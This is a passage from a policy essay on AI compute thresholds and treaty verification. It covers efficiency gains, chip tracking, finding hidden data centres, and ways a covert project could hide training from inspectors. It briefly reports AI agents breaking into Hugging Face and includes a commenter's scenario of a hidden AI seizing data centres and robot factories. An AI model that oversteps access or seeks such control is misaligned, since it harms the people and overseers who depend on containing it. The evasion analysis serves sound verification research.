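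This is the best available evidence that a threshold in current law is already out of date. McCandlish agreed, saying that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had described 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most, because he believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. He cannot see their figures, so this is a guess, and it flatters Anthropic. But Anthropic deserves some credence, because it is arguing for stricter rules on itself and gave away a commercial secret to do so.

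However, Anthropic disclosed no figure for any single model, and its statement covers only "most" of the models it has "released", which excludes some released models and all unreleased ones. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on compute verification, and pointed to a clarification from McCandlish that the totals include post-training. Another user replied that covert projects must be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

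Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the compute behind frontier models, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He thinks the models below 10²⁶ were earlier versions of Opus. In his example, Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and methods that became available later in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three. A developer would then still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match Fable 5.0, and more to match Fable 5.2. These numbers are guesses, and Nesov had to lower his earlier guesses about Opus because of the disclosure.

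He is probably right that the very best models still need more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but a factor of three keeps the threshold useful for only another year at the low rate and about six months at the middle rate. His reply is more useful against the idea that a small hidden project could already train a frontier model. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and "considerably less" might mean 20,000 chips or 2,000.

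Moving the threshold to 10²⁵ would bring more of Anthropic's models under regulation, but it would not cover some of the strongest open models, such as Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek's V4-Flash.

### What belongs in the total

There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run, while the EU counts everything meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler thought the exact method mattered little, since pretraining compute was growing about fourfold a year and a large developer would soon far exceed any threshold. That reasoning makes sense for a reporting requirement, but under a ban, developers would aim to finish just below the limit, as V4-Pro happened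 to do with the EU's threshold, and any disputed item could determine whether a model was over it.

Post-training is the largest item in dispute, and Heim and Koessler would leave it out. They argue that scaling laws describe pretraining, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the total, or 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of for a general model. Developers around the world also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and regulators could hardly remeasure it each time. But Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its pretraining compute by 5 to 20 would. A model just under the European threshold could then perform like one pretrained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

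Post-training can make a model much more capable while adding little compute. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Adding post-training compute to the total, as the EU does, therefore does little to keep a fixed threshold useful. R1's post-training, for example, added only about 5 per cent to V3's compute.

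Distillation is harder still to count fairly. Suppose a developer distils R1 with the 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks sufficient. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so generating the text takes:

2 × 37 billion × 4 billion ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The EU's rule includes this, but it is a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ FLOP. The student's total excludes the 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train R1. If regulators included it, a student model with 1.5 billion parameters that runs on a laptop would exceed the compute limit in MIRI's ban. Neither count is a good measure of what the student can do.

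Developers can also keep adding to an old model. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic both continue pretraining existing models and release several versions along the way. If the compute count restarts with each version, a developer could train with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, release the result, and add another 9 × 10²⁴ without crossing a 10²⁵ threshold. If the count carries over, anyone who makes a trivial change to a large downloaded model inherits its whole total. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as a new model if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and otherwise as a derivative of the old one.

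Heim and Koessler prefer to count operations of any kind, because training might one day use integers. Under a treaty that counted only floating-point operations (FLOP), such a run would total nearly zero.

Training compute doesn't include the compute used to run the model afterwards. A single request takes very little, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that the total across all users can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. A thousand H100s running V4-Flash for a year at 20 per cent of their peak would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice its pretraining compute. Most of that would go to serving ordinary customers, but running a reasoning model for longer also improves its answers.

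Running a model is also getting cheaper. Based on the open-model prices mentioned earlier, algorithmic progress alone cuts the price by a factor of about three each year. An operator with a fixed budget could therefore give the same model three times as much reasoning each year without changing its training total. Longer reasoning does not improve every ability, and its benefits level off, so this is a smaller problem for a threshold than post-training. But a threshold set by testing a model with short answers will be too high.

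### Lowering the number

The parties could lower the limit every year by the expected efficiency gain. Suppose they forbid runs above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027 and divide the limit by ten each year. By 2030 the limit would be 10²² FLOP, which a server with eight H100s reaches in 36 days. Gundlach and colleagues used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as their figure for notable models in 2023, so the 2030 limit would prohibit training runs the size of those behind many well-known 2023 models. If the parties instead divided the limit by three each year, it would be 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP in 2030, and renting the hardware for a run of that size costs about half a million dollars.

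The main drawback of lowering the limit is that it catches harmless runs that the old limit allowed. There seems to be no published count of these runs, so the rental prices in the earlier table have to serve as a rough guide. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, or $140 million, affects only a few very rich developers. A limit of 10²⁵ could affect a well-funded start-up, 10²⁴ would cover many companies with a specialised product, and 10²² would cover a university department with one good server. More people can afford a run as the price falls, but there is no reason to think that the number of dangerous projects grows in proportion. MIRI thinks 10²² is high enough that hobbyists won't break the rule by accident, which is probably true of hobbyists but not of universities.

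A schedule also requires the parties to predict the rate of efficiency gains years ahead, and errors compound. If they divide the limit by ten each year while efficiency only triples, after three years the limit is 37 times lower than it needed to be. If they divide it by three each year while efficiency grows tenfold, after three years a developer just under the limit has 37 times the effective compute the parties meant to allow.

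The parties could instead choose a reference model and measure each year the least compute anyone has needed to match it. Later reviews would correct earlier mistakes, but each would rest on very few models. If the parties had accepted without further checks that Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5, they would have cut the limit elevenfold in under six months, though better methods may explain only part of the difference in compute. The reviews would also miss any method that a government kept secret, so the parties would have to set the limit below the measured figure, which would forbid still more harmless training runs.

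Lowering the limit doesn't affect models that developers have already trained and released. Each reduction also means inspectors have to detect smaller groups of chips, which may be the bigger problem.

Heim and Koessler point out that a limit may sometimes need to rise instead. Regulators might learn that models of a given size pose little risk, or society might get better at withstanding attacks. Better algorithms and cheaper chips also let poorer developers reach the threshold, which makes oversight more expensive and the duties harder to bear. In 2024 they expected efficiency gains to gradually weaken the link between compute and risk. Legislators might keep up if efficiency triples each year, but if it grows tenfold each year and the law takes two years to amend, the threshold will be out by a factor of a hundred when the amendment passes.

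### Separate rules for post-training and for large companies

Since post-training adds little to total training compute, it needs its own limit. The two published limits are 10²³ FLOP in MIRI's proposal and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in SB 1047. DeepSeek's figures imply that the reinforcement learning that taught R1-Zero to reason took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, if its chips worked as fast as they did in pretraining. That is 250 times below SB 1047's limit. It is just above MIRI's, but the run might not have exceeded that limit either, since the true figure is probably lower. The separate training that produced R1 itself took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, half of MIRI's limit.

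A limit that reliably covered such post-training would have to be nearer 10²² FLOP, and would have to fall as post-training methods improved. It would then cover many businesses that adapt existing models to their own work. It would also have to apply to the total compute used in all rounds of post-training, or a developer could split one forbidden job into ten permitted ones. Someone would have to record that total for every copy of every model, which is nearly impossible for models that anyone can download.

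Another fix is to make the duties depend on the developer. Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and its requirements would vary with company size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One of the bill's sponsors says it would cover only a handful of companies. This approach addresses Sacks's complaint that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". It also avoids much of the dispute over compute totals, because a regulator who supervises the whole company doesn't have to decide where one training run ends and the next begins.

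A threshold based on company size misses small developers with good methods. It might not have applied to DeepSeek in 2024, when the company had far less money than it has now. This weakness is worse for an international agreement, because a secret state project has no revenue and need not be part of any company. Inspectors can't learn anything about such a project from company size. Company thresholds can reduce the burden on start-ups within a country, but they can't replace a limit on the training itself.

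### A low threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter, not to decide what a developer may do. Developers above the threshold would notify the regulator and test their models, and the regulator would use the results to decide which precautions to require. It could require some precautions from the start, provided it dropped any that turned out to be unnecessary.

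A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would stop harmless projects above the line, whereas a filter would only require their developers to submit a notification and perhaps run some tests. Parties can therefore set a much lower threshold for a filter than for a ban, and a lower threshold lasts longer. At the middle rate, a filter at 10²³ FLOP would keep covering a capability that takes 10²⁶ today for three years, compared with one year for a ban at 10²⁵. Someone would still have to read the notifications and judge the tests, and there would be more of both as the threshold falls. Many would concern models that don't matter to the agreement.

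The filter's other weakness is that it misses any model trained with less compute than the threshold. A law with a threshold of 10²⁵ would have missed V3 whether it required tests or banned larger runs. Testing also comes after a model exists, and MIRI wants limits that apply before training because a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. Honest developers could notify the regulator of planned runs, which would let it question them before they start.

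MIRI's two limits already combine a filter with a ban, requiring approval and monitoring for training runs from 10²² FLOP and prohibiting them from 10²⁴. This is more robust than either limit alone, since the parties could lower the ban's threshold after seeing what monitored runs achieve. But Heim and Koessler designed their filter for companies that mostly obey the law and report their own compute. A government that means to break an agreement will not report its runs, and inspectors can apply the filter to them only if they know where its chips are.

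## Tracking chips and finding hidden ones as the compute needed falls

Efficiency gains hinder the search for hidden chips more than the tracking of new ones, because a violation that needs fewer chips fits in a smaller data centre, which looks like many other buildings.

### Following new chips from the factory

In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would follow every accelerator from the factory to a monitored data centre. Much of the checking would be bookkeeping. If a factory passes 100,000 processors in a month, the packaging plant has to account for all of them, finished or scrapped. Memory makers would provide a separate count, since each model of accelerator uses a fixed number of memory stacks. The parties would also refuse by default to send chip-making machines outside the regime. If all this failed, they could stop production altogether.

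The tracking procedure is the same whether a violation takes 30,000 chips or 300, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking independent of the threshold in principle. They concede that a cheater who needed fewer chips could more easily divert enough of them in transit, but they find no cluster size at which tracking stops working.

The registry would have to become more accurate as the number of chips needed fell, because an error rate that is harmless under a high threshold could be serious under a low one. Suppose factories make 10 million accelerators a year and inspectors lose track of one in a thousand, or 10,000 a year. If a single cheat got them all, it would need more than three years to collect 32,500 chips, four months to collect 3,250, and 12 days to collect 325. This is a worst case, since most of the missing chips would be broken or miscounted.

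A government might also build its own chip factory in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is infeasible for frontier chips because the factories are too large and complex, and they expect it to remain so for some years. It would become more realistic if a violation needed only a few modest chips. Even then, the factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so inspectors would lose the ability to find secret data centres before they lost the ability to find secret factories.

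The best-known recent plan for such a regime is in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. It recommends Plan A, a deal in which the United States and China put their chips in data centres that the other can audit. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, calls control of new chips "easy" in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) because, he says, all the companies that design or make them are in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. Auditors from both countries would check that the factories shipped only to licensed customers. Alexander thinks something like this already exists and only needs tightening.

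Recent experience with export controls is less encouraging. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, says Chinese companies and the Chinese military now have $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, that would be 250,000 chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws.

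This is weak evidence against registration, because export controls mostly vet the buyer and don't track each chip after the sale. China also has no interest in enforcing American restrictions on itself, whereas under Plan A it would want to know where America's chips were. But inspectors would also have to find any chips that have already leaked.

### Finding chips that people already own

Governments would declare most of their existing chips on joining an agreement, and inspectors would look for the rest. They could start with sales records. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace all but around a million of these. That million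 would be a very loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Inspectors can also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had traced only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings. It was looking for large sites it could confirm from public sources, so inspectors with legal powers should do much better. They would find chips more easily if a company had kept poor records than if a government controlled the records and wanted to hide something.

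Inspectors can also look for the buildings themselves. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is often visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes of facility:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual for a building of this size |
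| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few outdoor condensers | Similar to ordinary air conditioning |

A hall for 10,000 H100s takes up about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small hall stands out. A 100-chip facility fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

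The main test of finding data centres by satellite comes from Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise them in images. It found every facility above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The sample included no facilities between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's detection limit could be anywhere in that range, which corresponds to about 3,200 to 10,000 H100s.

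Electricity records provide another clue, because a data centre draws about the same power day and night, while most businesses use much less at night. But aluminium smelters, chip factories and paper mills also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A load of 10 MW is therefore large enough to notice, but inspectors would still have to identify what was using it.

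The number of possible sites grows quickly as the facilities get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A hundred teams each inspecting one site a week could visit 1,325 sites in about three months, but would need almost six years to visit 30,000. At 0.1 MW, they would also have to consider ordinary businesses that use similar amounts of power, and the United States alone has millions of these.

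Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that the chance of finding one falls sharply below that size. They treat that size as the point below which enforcement by search breaks down, though they warn that the figure rests on a single piece of open research, by Clymer. His work shows that facilities of this size can be detected, but it doesn't show that smaller ones would escape detection. Intelligence agencies may have better methods, and combining satellite images with power records should help.

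This assumes that nobody is hiding the facility. A government can disguise or suppress many of the signs, and it can refuse inspectors access to its airspace and electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a government trying to hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might succeed, although they consider 100,000 difficult to conceal. The usual figure of 10,000 is therefore too optimistic when a state breaks the agreement on purpose, which is the case that matters most.

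Whistleblowers and spies might find hidden chips more reliably than satellites, since they don't depend on what a building looks like, but someone who knows about the project has to be willing to talk. A facility with 300 chips needs fewer staff, suppliers and permits than one with 30,000, so smaller violations are also harder to detect this way.

### When a violation becomes small enough to hide

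An H100's peak in the usual 16-bit format is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the round figure of 10¹⁵ used so far. At 40 per cent of that peak, one chip does the following in 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds:

9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 32,500 H100s for 90 days, a run of 10²⁵ needs 3,250, and a run of 10²⁴ needs 325. Only the largest run would fill a facility above the breaking point.

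The table shows how long it takes for a 90-day run to need fewer than 10,000 H100s at the three rates of efficiency gain.

| Compute the capability needs today | H100s for 90 days | Below 10,000 at 3x a year | At 10x a year | At 20x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 325,000 | 3.2 years | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 | 13 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | Already below | Already below | Already below |
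| 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 | Already below | Already below | Already below |

The 10²⁶ FLOP row is the most relevant to current models, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 releases with less compute than that. At the middle rate, a hidden project could train such a model with fewer than 10,000 H100s by about June 2027. If a state can hide up to 100,000 chips, it could already train one.

Two of the table's assumptions could be wrong, in opposite directions. A project that trained for a year instead of 90 days would need only about 8,000 H100s for 10²⁶ FLOP, which is already below 10,000. But a project also needs chips for experiments. If experiments took three times as much compute as the final run over the same period, the project would need 130,000 chips, and the number needed would fall below 10,000 about seven months later than in the table at the middle rate and 15 months later at the low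 rate. A project that copied published methods could avoid many of these experiments.

Better detection would also help only briefly. If inspectors learned to find facilities with 1,000 H100s as reliably as they now find those with 10,000, they would gain one year at the middle rate and about two at the low rate. That would be a major technical achievement, and they would need to repeat it every year or two to keep up.

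MIRI hopes the very smallest projects will take long enough to make detection more likely, since 16 H100s would realistically need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. However, a cheat could get the same capability sooner by waiting for more efficient algorithms. At the middle rate, it could wait a year until the same model needed only 10²³ FLOP, then train it on 16 H100s in six months. The project would take 18 months, with the chips idle for the first 12. At the low rate, the fastest plan would take about two and a half years. Waiting works only if the cheat can get the new methods, so the long training time offers much less protection unless the agreement also slows research.

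### The hidden project in Plan A

Plan A assumes that inspectors will miss some chips. Alexander reports that the two countries could track down all but 1.5 per cent of existing chips. The scenario's detailed estimate, given with 80 per cent confidence, is that a Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. Alexander's figure is close to the pessimistic end of that range.

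Alexander applies the 1.5 per cent to China's own chips, while the detailed estimate refers to the whole world's. On Epoch AI's figures, 1.5 per cent would be about 17,000 of the 1.1 million chips attributed to China, or about 300,000 of the world's 20.2 million. If inspectors found 98.5 per cent of China's chips, the remaining 17,000 could still perform 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in 90 days, and 300,000 chips could perform 9 × 10²⁶.

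The deal in the scenario starts in 2029, when the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents, roughly half of them used for AI research and development. The range of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent then means 200,000 to 2.8 million hidden H100-equivalents. The scenario's covert project has about 500,000, or one for every 200 that the legal projects use for research.

Half a million H100s could perform 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, more than any of the published proposals would allow. Plan A therefore relies on the covert project being too slow to catch up with the legal ones, which keep improving, rather than on preventing large hidden training runs. It is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and make it faster and faster. A hidden project that reached that point first might gain a decisive military advantage.

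This reasoning rests on an estimate in AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post on research questions, that an intelligence explosion would go about six times slower with a tenth of the research compute (80 per cent interval 3.5 to 8). The covert project has a two-hundredth of the compute. If the same relationship holds over that larger gap, its intelligence explosion would go about 60 times slower, with a range of roughly 18 to 120. Progress that would take the legal projects two months would then take the covert one about ten years. Alexander, citing AI Futures Project's own calculation, gives a similar figure of "somewhere north of a decade".

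The argument is plausible, but the number depends on uncertain assumptions. AI Futures Project says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. It says most of the uncertainty about the effect of reduced compute comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. If efficiency gains depend less on large experiments than the model assumes, the covert project would catch up sooner.

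Plan A also makes AI research public, which would give the covert project new methods it didn't have to develop. To limit this, the plan calls for slowing algorithmic progress and having the legal projects improve mainly by using more compute, which a covert project can't copy. Methods that work only in very large training runs would be less of a problem, because a covert project would lack the compute to use them.

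backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure undermines this arrangement. On that reading, Plan A could publish new algorithms safely because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If leading models take less than 10²⁶ FLOP, unmonitored clusters may already be large enough. The numbers in the scenario support part of this concern. Its covert project could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in six days, and even the low end of the estimate, 200,000 hidden chips, is six times what the run needs in 90 days. To prevent such a run altogether, inspectors would have to find all but about 0.016 per cent of the world's chips in 2029.

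But Plan A already conceded that a covert project could train models of this size. We learn more from the disclosure about how small such a project could be, and it suggests that algorithms may account for more of recent progress than outsiders believed. That matters for estimating how quickly a covert project could advance. It doesn't by itself show that a 2026-level model would give a cheater an advantage in 2029, when legal models would be much better.

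Under a complete halt, the legal models would not improve, so the same hidden chips would be more valuable. In a LessWrong discussion of the scenario, AI Futures Project argued that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little geopolitical advantage in Plan A, but might gain a significant one under a halt if it made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient over a decade. A commenter disagreed that this made Plan A safer, arguing that a hidden AI in Plan A might take control of some of the huge legal data centres and robot factories, whereas under a halt it would have to build its own, and others would probably notice.

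The same commenter pointed out that most GPUs may fail after about five years. A covert project would eventually run out of hardware if registration kept it from getting new chips. This would constrain a project that needed ten years. It would offer little protection at the middle rate, because the compute needed for a given capability would fall 100,000-fold before the chips wore out. If research slowed and the compute needed fell only 1.6-fold a year, it would fall about tenfold in five years, and the loss of chips would matter much more.

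### Faster chips and scattered sites

Better hardware also reduces the number of chips needed for a violation. Satellites and power meters detect heat and electricity use, so the breaking point of 10,000 H100-equivalents is actually a power level of about 10 MW. If new chips do twice as much work for the same power, a 10 MW building can hold the equivalent of 20,000 H100s.

Better chips reduce the power a run needs, but much less than better algorithms do. Suppose, for illustration, that chips do 35% more work per watt each year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 32.5 MW with H100s. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the power needed would fall below 10 MW in 13 months without better chips and in 10 months with them. If algorithmic efficiency rose tenfold each year, better chips would shorten the time by less than a month. If algorithms stopped improving, better chips alone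 would take about four years to bring the power below 10 MW.

Hardware progress is also easier for an agreement to contain than algorithmic progress. A covert project can run a better algorithm on its old chips, but it needs new chips to benefit from better hardware. If registration works, the project has only the chips it held when the agreement began. Faster chips then matter mainly because they increase the computing power that can be hidden before that date.

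Because the world's stock of AI compute is growing, a later search would miss more of it even if inspectors missed the same percentage. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier projection from 2025, expected the stock to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027, through both better chips and higher production. If inspectors always missed 1.5 per cent, the hidden amount would grow tenfold over the same period, from 150,000 H100-equivalents to 1.5 million.

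Training over slow networks is harder to contain. Newer methods let groups of chips train separate copies of the model for many steps before combining the results, so a developer could spread one run over distant sites without fast links between them. A developer could then split a violation that took 32,500 chips across 33 sites with about 1,000 chips each, all below the breaking point.

Spreading the chips out has a cost for the cheat, because inspectors need to find only one site to learn that something is wrong. Suppose they have a 5 per cent chance of finding each site, independently of the others. With 33 sites, the chance of finding at least one is:

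1 − 0.95³³ ≈ 82 per cent

That might be enough to deter a government. But if efficiency improves tenfold, the same model takes about 3,250 chips, spread across three or four sites, and the chance falls to between 14 and 19 per cent. Distributed training is therefore a manageable problem when a violation needs many chips, but it becomes much more serious as that number falls.

As the compute needed falls, untracked chips could also become useful for a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only AI accelerators, leaving out gaming cards and ordinary processors, but they warn that training over slow networks could make these usable too. Suppose a gaming card does a fifth of an H100's work. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than 160,000 cards, which would be very hard to organise. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP over the same period would take about 1,600, fewer than the number of accelerators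 DeepSeek used for V3. To prevent such a run, the parties would have to register gaming cards, which are sold to the public, and the tracking of new chips would then depend on the threshold.

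## What verification hardware can and cannot check

Once inspectors know where a chip is, they can find out what it has been doing by attaching equipment to it or using features built into it. These hardware-enabled mechanisms work on one chip or one cluster at a time, so their readings stay correct even when a violation needs less compute. But small errors matter more as the compute needed for a violation falls, and the equipment may keep enforcing an outdated limit.

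| Design | What it records | Who checks | What a passed check shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training snapshots | Fingerprints of the model's parameters at intervals | Inspectors, by re-running samples of the training | The declared code and data produced the model |
| Expiring offline licence | Operations or time used | The chip, and the authority that renews the licence | The chip stayed within its allowance |
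| Location by signal delay | How fast the chip answers a server | Whoever runs the server | The chip is within a certain distance |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | The chip's memory and its traffic with other chips | A secure processor sealed in beside the chip | The chip followed the rules currently loaded |
| Network tap | Fingerprints of the data on the cables | Both parties, in a sealed audit room | The declared jobs explain the traffic |
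| Power sensor | Electricity use | Inspectors, by comparison with the declared jobs | The chips were about as busy as declared |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect features inside the chip to eventually leave the smallest margins of error. Taps and sensors have the advantage that engineers can add them to chips already in use. Their approach also relies on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, which need no new technology.

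### A training run, logged and partly repeated

The most thorough check is to repeat some of the training. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should periodically log a hash of the model's parameters during training. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file, so a developer can hand over hashes without revealing its model. The developer keeps the full snapshots of the parameters, the code and the data, and inspectors later re-run short stretches of training to check whether one snapshot leads to the next.

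Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and a company declares a training run on 2,500 H100s for 100 days. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the run takes 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is legal. The check could go like this:

1. Before training, the company gives the inspectors hashes of its code, its training data and the model's random starting parameters.
2. Every hour, it saves the parameters on its own storage and sends out their hash. After 100 days the inspectors hold 2,400 hashes, and the company can no longer rewrite the history behind them.
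3. The inspectors pick 24 of the 2,400 hours at random.
4. For each of these hours, the company brings the opening snapshot and the data into a sealed room on its own site. A computer there hashes them and compares the results with the hashes from steps 1 and 2.
5. Chips in the room repeat the hour of training.
6. The computer compares the resulting parameters with the snapshot that the company saved at the end of the hour. Only the verdict leaves the room.

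Each hour of the original training run used 2,500 chip-hours. A room with 250 H100s would need ten hours to repeat one hour of the run and ten days to repeat 24 of those hours, which is 1 per cent of the training.

Both parties have to trust the computer in that room, and Scher and Thiergart thought such a computer would be hard to arrange. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, suggests that each party bring its own small, simple computer to give instructions to powerful chips that nobody trusts. Those chips receive the inputs but never the result that the company claimed, so a tampered chip can't copy it. The two small computers have to agree before anything leaves the room.

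The draft describes this process for a single user's request, but a training run is harder to check. When chips only serve customers, taps can surround groups of a few hundred chips, and the heaviest traffic stays inside each group. For training, the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or capture the traffic between its chips.

Repeating a computation can also give slightly different results, even when no one is cheating. Chips round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and in a mixture-of-experts model a tiny difference can send a token to another expert. At a workshop in May, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that deals with this problem, according to the organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The prototype checks a model's answers to users, but the organisers list evidence about training, including how much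 computation it used, as a direction for future research.

How much a sample catches depends on how much of the record is false. If a fraction f of the hours is false, the chance that n randomly chosen hours include at least one false one is about:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the inspectors repeat 24 hours of the run, they have a 92 per cent chance of catching a company that falsified a tenth of it, but only a 21 per cent chance if the company falsified a hundredth. To reach 95 per cent in the second case, they would have to repeat about 280 hours, or 12 per cent of the run. Shorter segments would reduce the work, but the company would have to store many more snapshots, and one snapshot of a large model can be hundreds of gigabytes or more.

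A 21 per cent chance may still be enough to deter cheating. A government that cheats in secret has to avoid detection every time, and it will be deterred if the harm from exposure, multiplied by the chance of exposure, is greater than what it hopes to gain.

Efficiency gains hardly affect this part of the check, because inspectors can log and sample a run of any size in the same way. The bigger weakness is that a match doesn't show how the training data were produced. If the data included answers written by a stronger model that the company trained in secret, the re-run would still reproduce the sampled hour perfectly, because the company did train on those answers. Baker and colleagues list testing for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as an unsolved problem.

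### Work hidden in spare chip time

A party that wants to cheat has little reason to falsify a declared run if it can train the forbidden model between other jobs without declaring it. Accounting for chip time is meant to rule this out, but it works only if inspectors know how long each job should have taken.

Suppose an operator of 10,000 H100s declares that its jobs ran at 34 per cent of peak speed, the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3, when better engineering would let them run at 40 per cent. The operator could finish the jobs in 85 per cent of the declared time and use the rest for undeclared work. Over 100 days, that would provide 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1.5 times the compute used to pretrain V3. The declared jobs would still pass a re-run because they are genuine. The hidden compute is too little for a run that exceeds a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, but enough for five runs that each exceed a limit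 of 10²⁴.

Baker and colleagues also consider it an open problem to work out how fast a given job can run on a given cluster and how much power the chips should draw. Power meters would help, since hidden work also uses electricity. But *AViD Workshop 2026* describes sensor readings as noisy and coarse, and the work on telling jobs apart by their power use as initial. These margins of error matter more as violations shrink, so efficiency gains damage this part of workload verification most.

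*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* discusses stricter measures, including a "proof of memory". In one version, inspectors choose data to fill the chips' memory and then query the chips about it, so that no room remains for an undeclared model. The aim is to account for more than 95 per cent of the computation. In a hall of 10,000 chips, the remaining 5 per cent equals 500 chips, about as many as the 512 DeepSeek used for the reinforcement learning behind R1, which took less than two weeks. The proposal also includes wiping the chips' memory every few minutes to stop developers from moving newly trained parameters to the machines that would use them.

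Network limits are also designed around a particular compute threshold. Scher and Thiergart's groups of 128 chips would have only slow links to one another, but at the usual 40 per cent of peak, one group of H100s can perform 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days. If a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, one group could train it in that time after about 16 months of efficiency gains at the middle rate, or less than three years at the low rate. The parties could make the groups smaller, but a large model needs many chips to serve customers, so smaller groups would eventually interfere with permitted work.

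The same applies to taps that surround a few hundred chips. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 290 H100s for 100 days, so it could fit inside the tap, and its constant internal traffic would never cross it. The training data would still have to come in and the finished model would have to go out, and inspectors could notice either if they required an explanation for everything that crosses the boundary.

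Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring will still work as algorithms become more efficient because it applies to each chip. This argument therefore holds for a device that records what an individual chip computes, but not for checks that assume a small enough group of chips doesn't matter, or that rely on a total with a margin of error. Baker and colleagues limit their designs to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. DeepSeek-V3, which used 2,048 chips for about two months, is near the bottom of that range, and the run on 290 chips is well below it.

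### Limits that the parties can change

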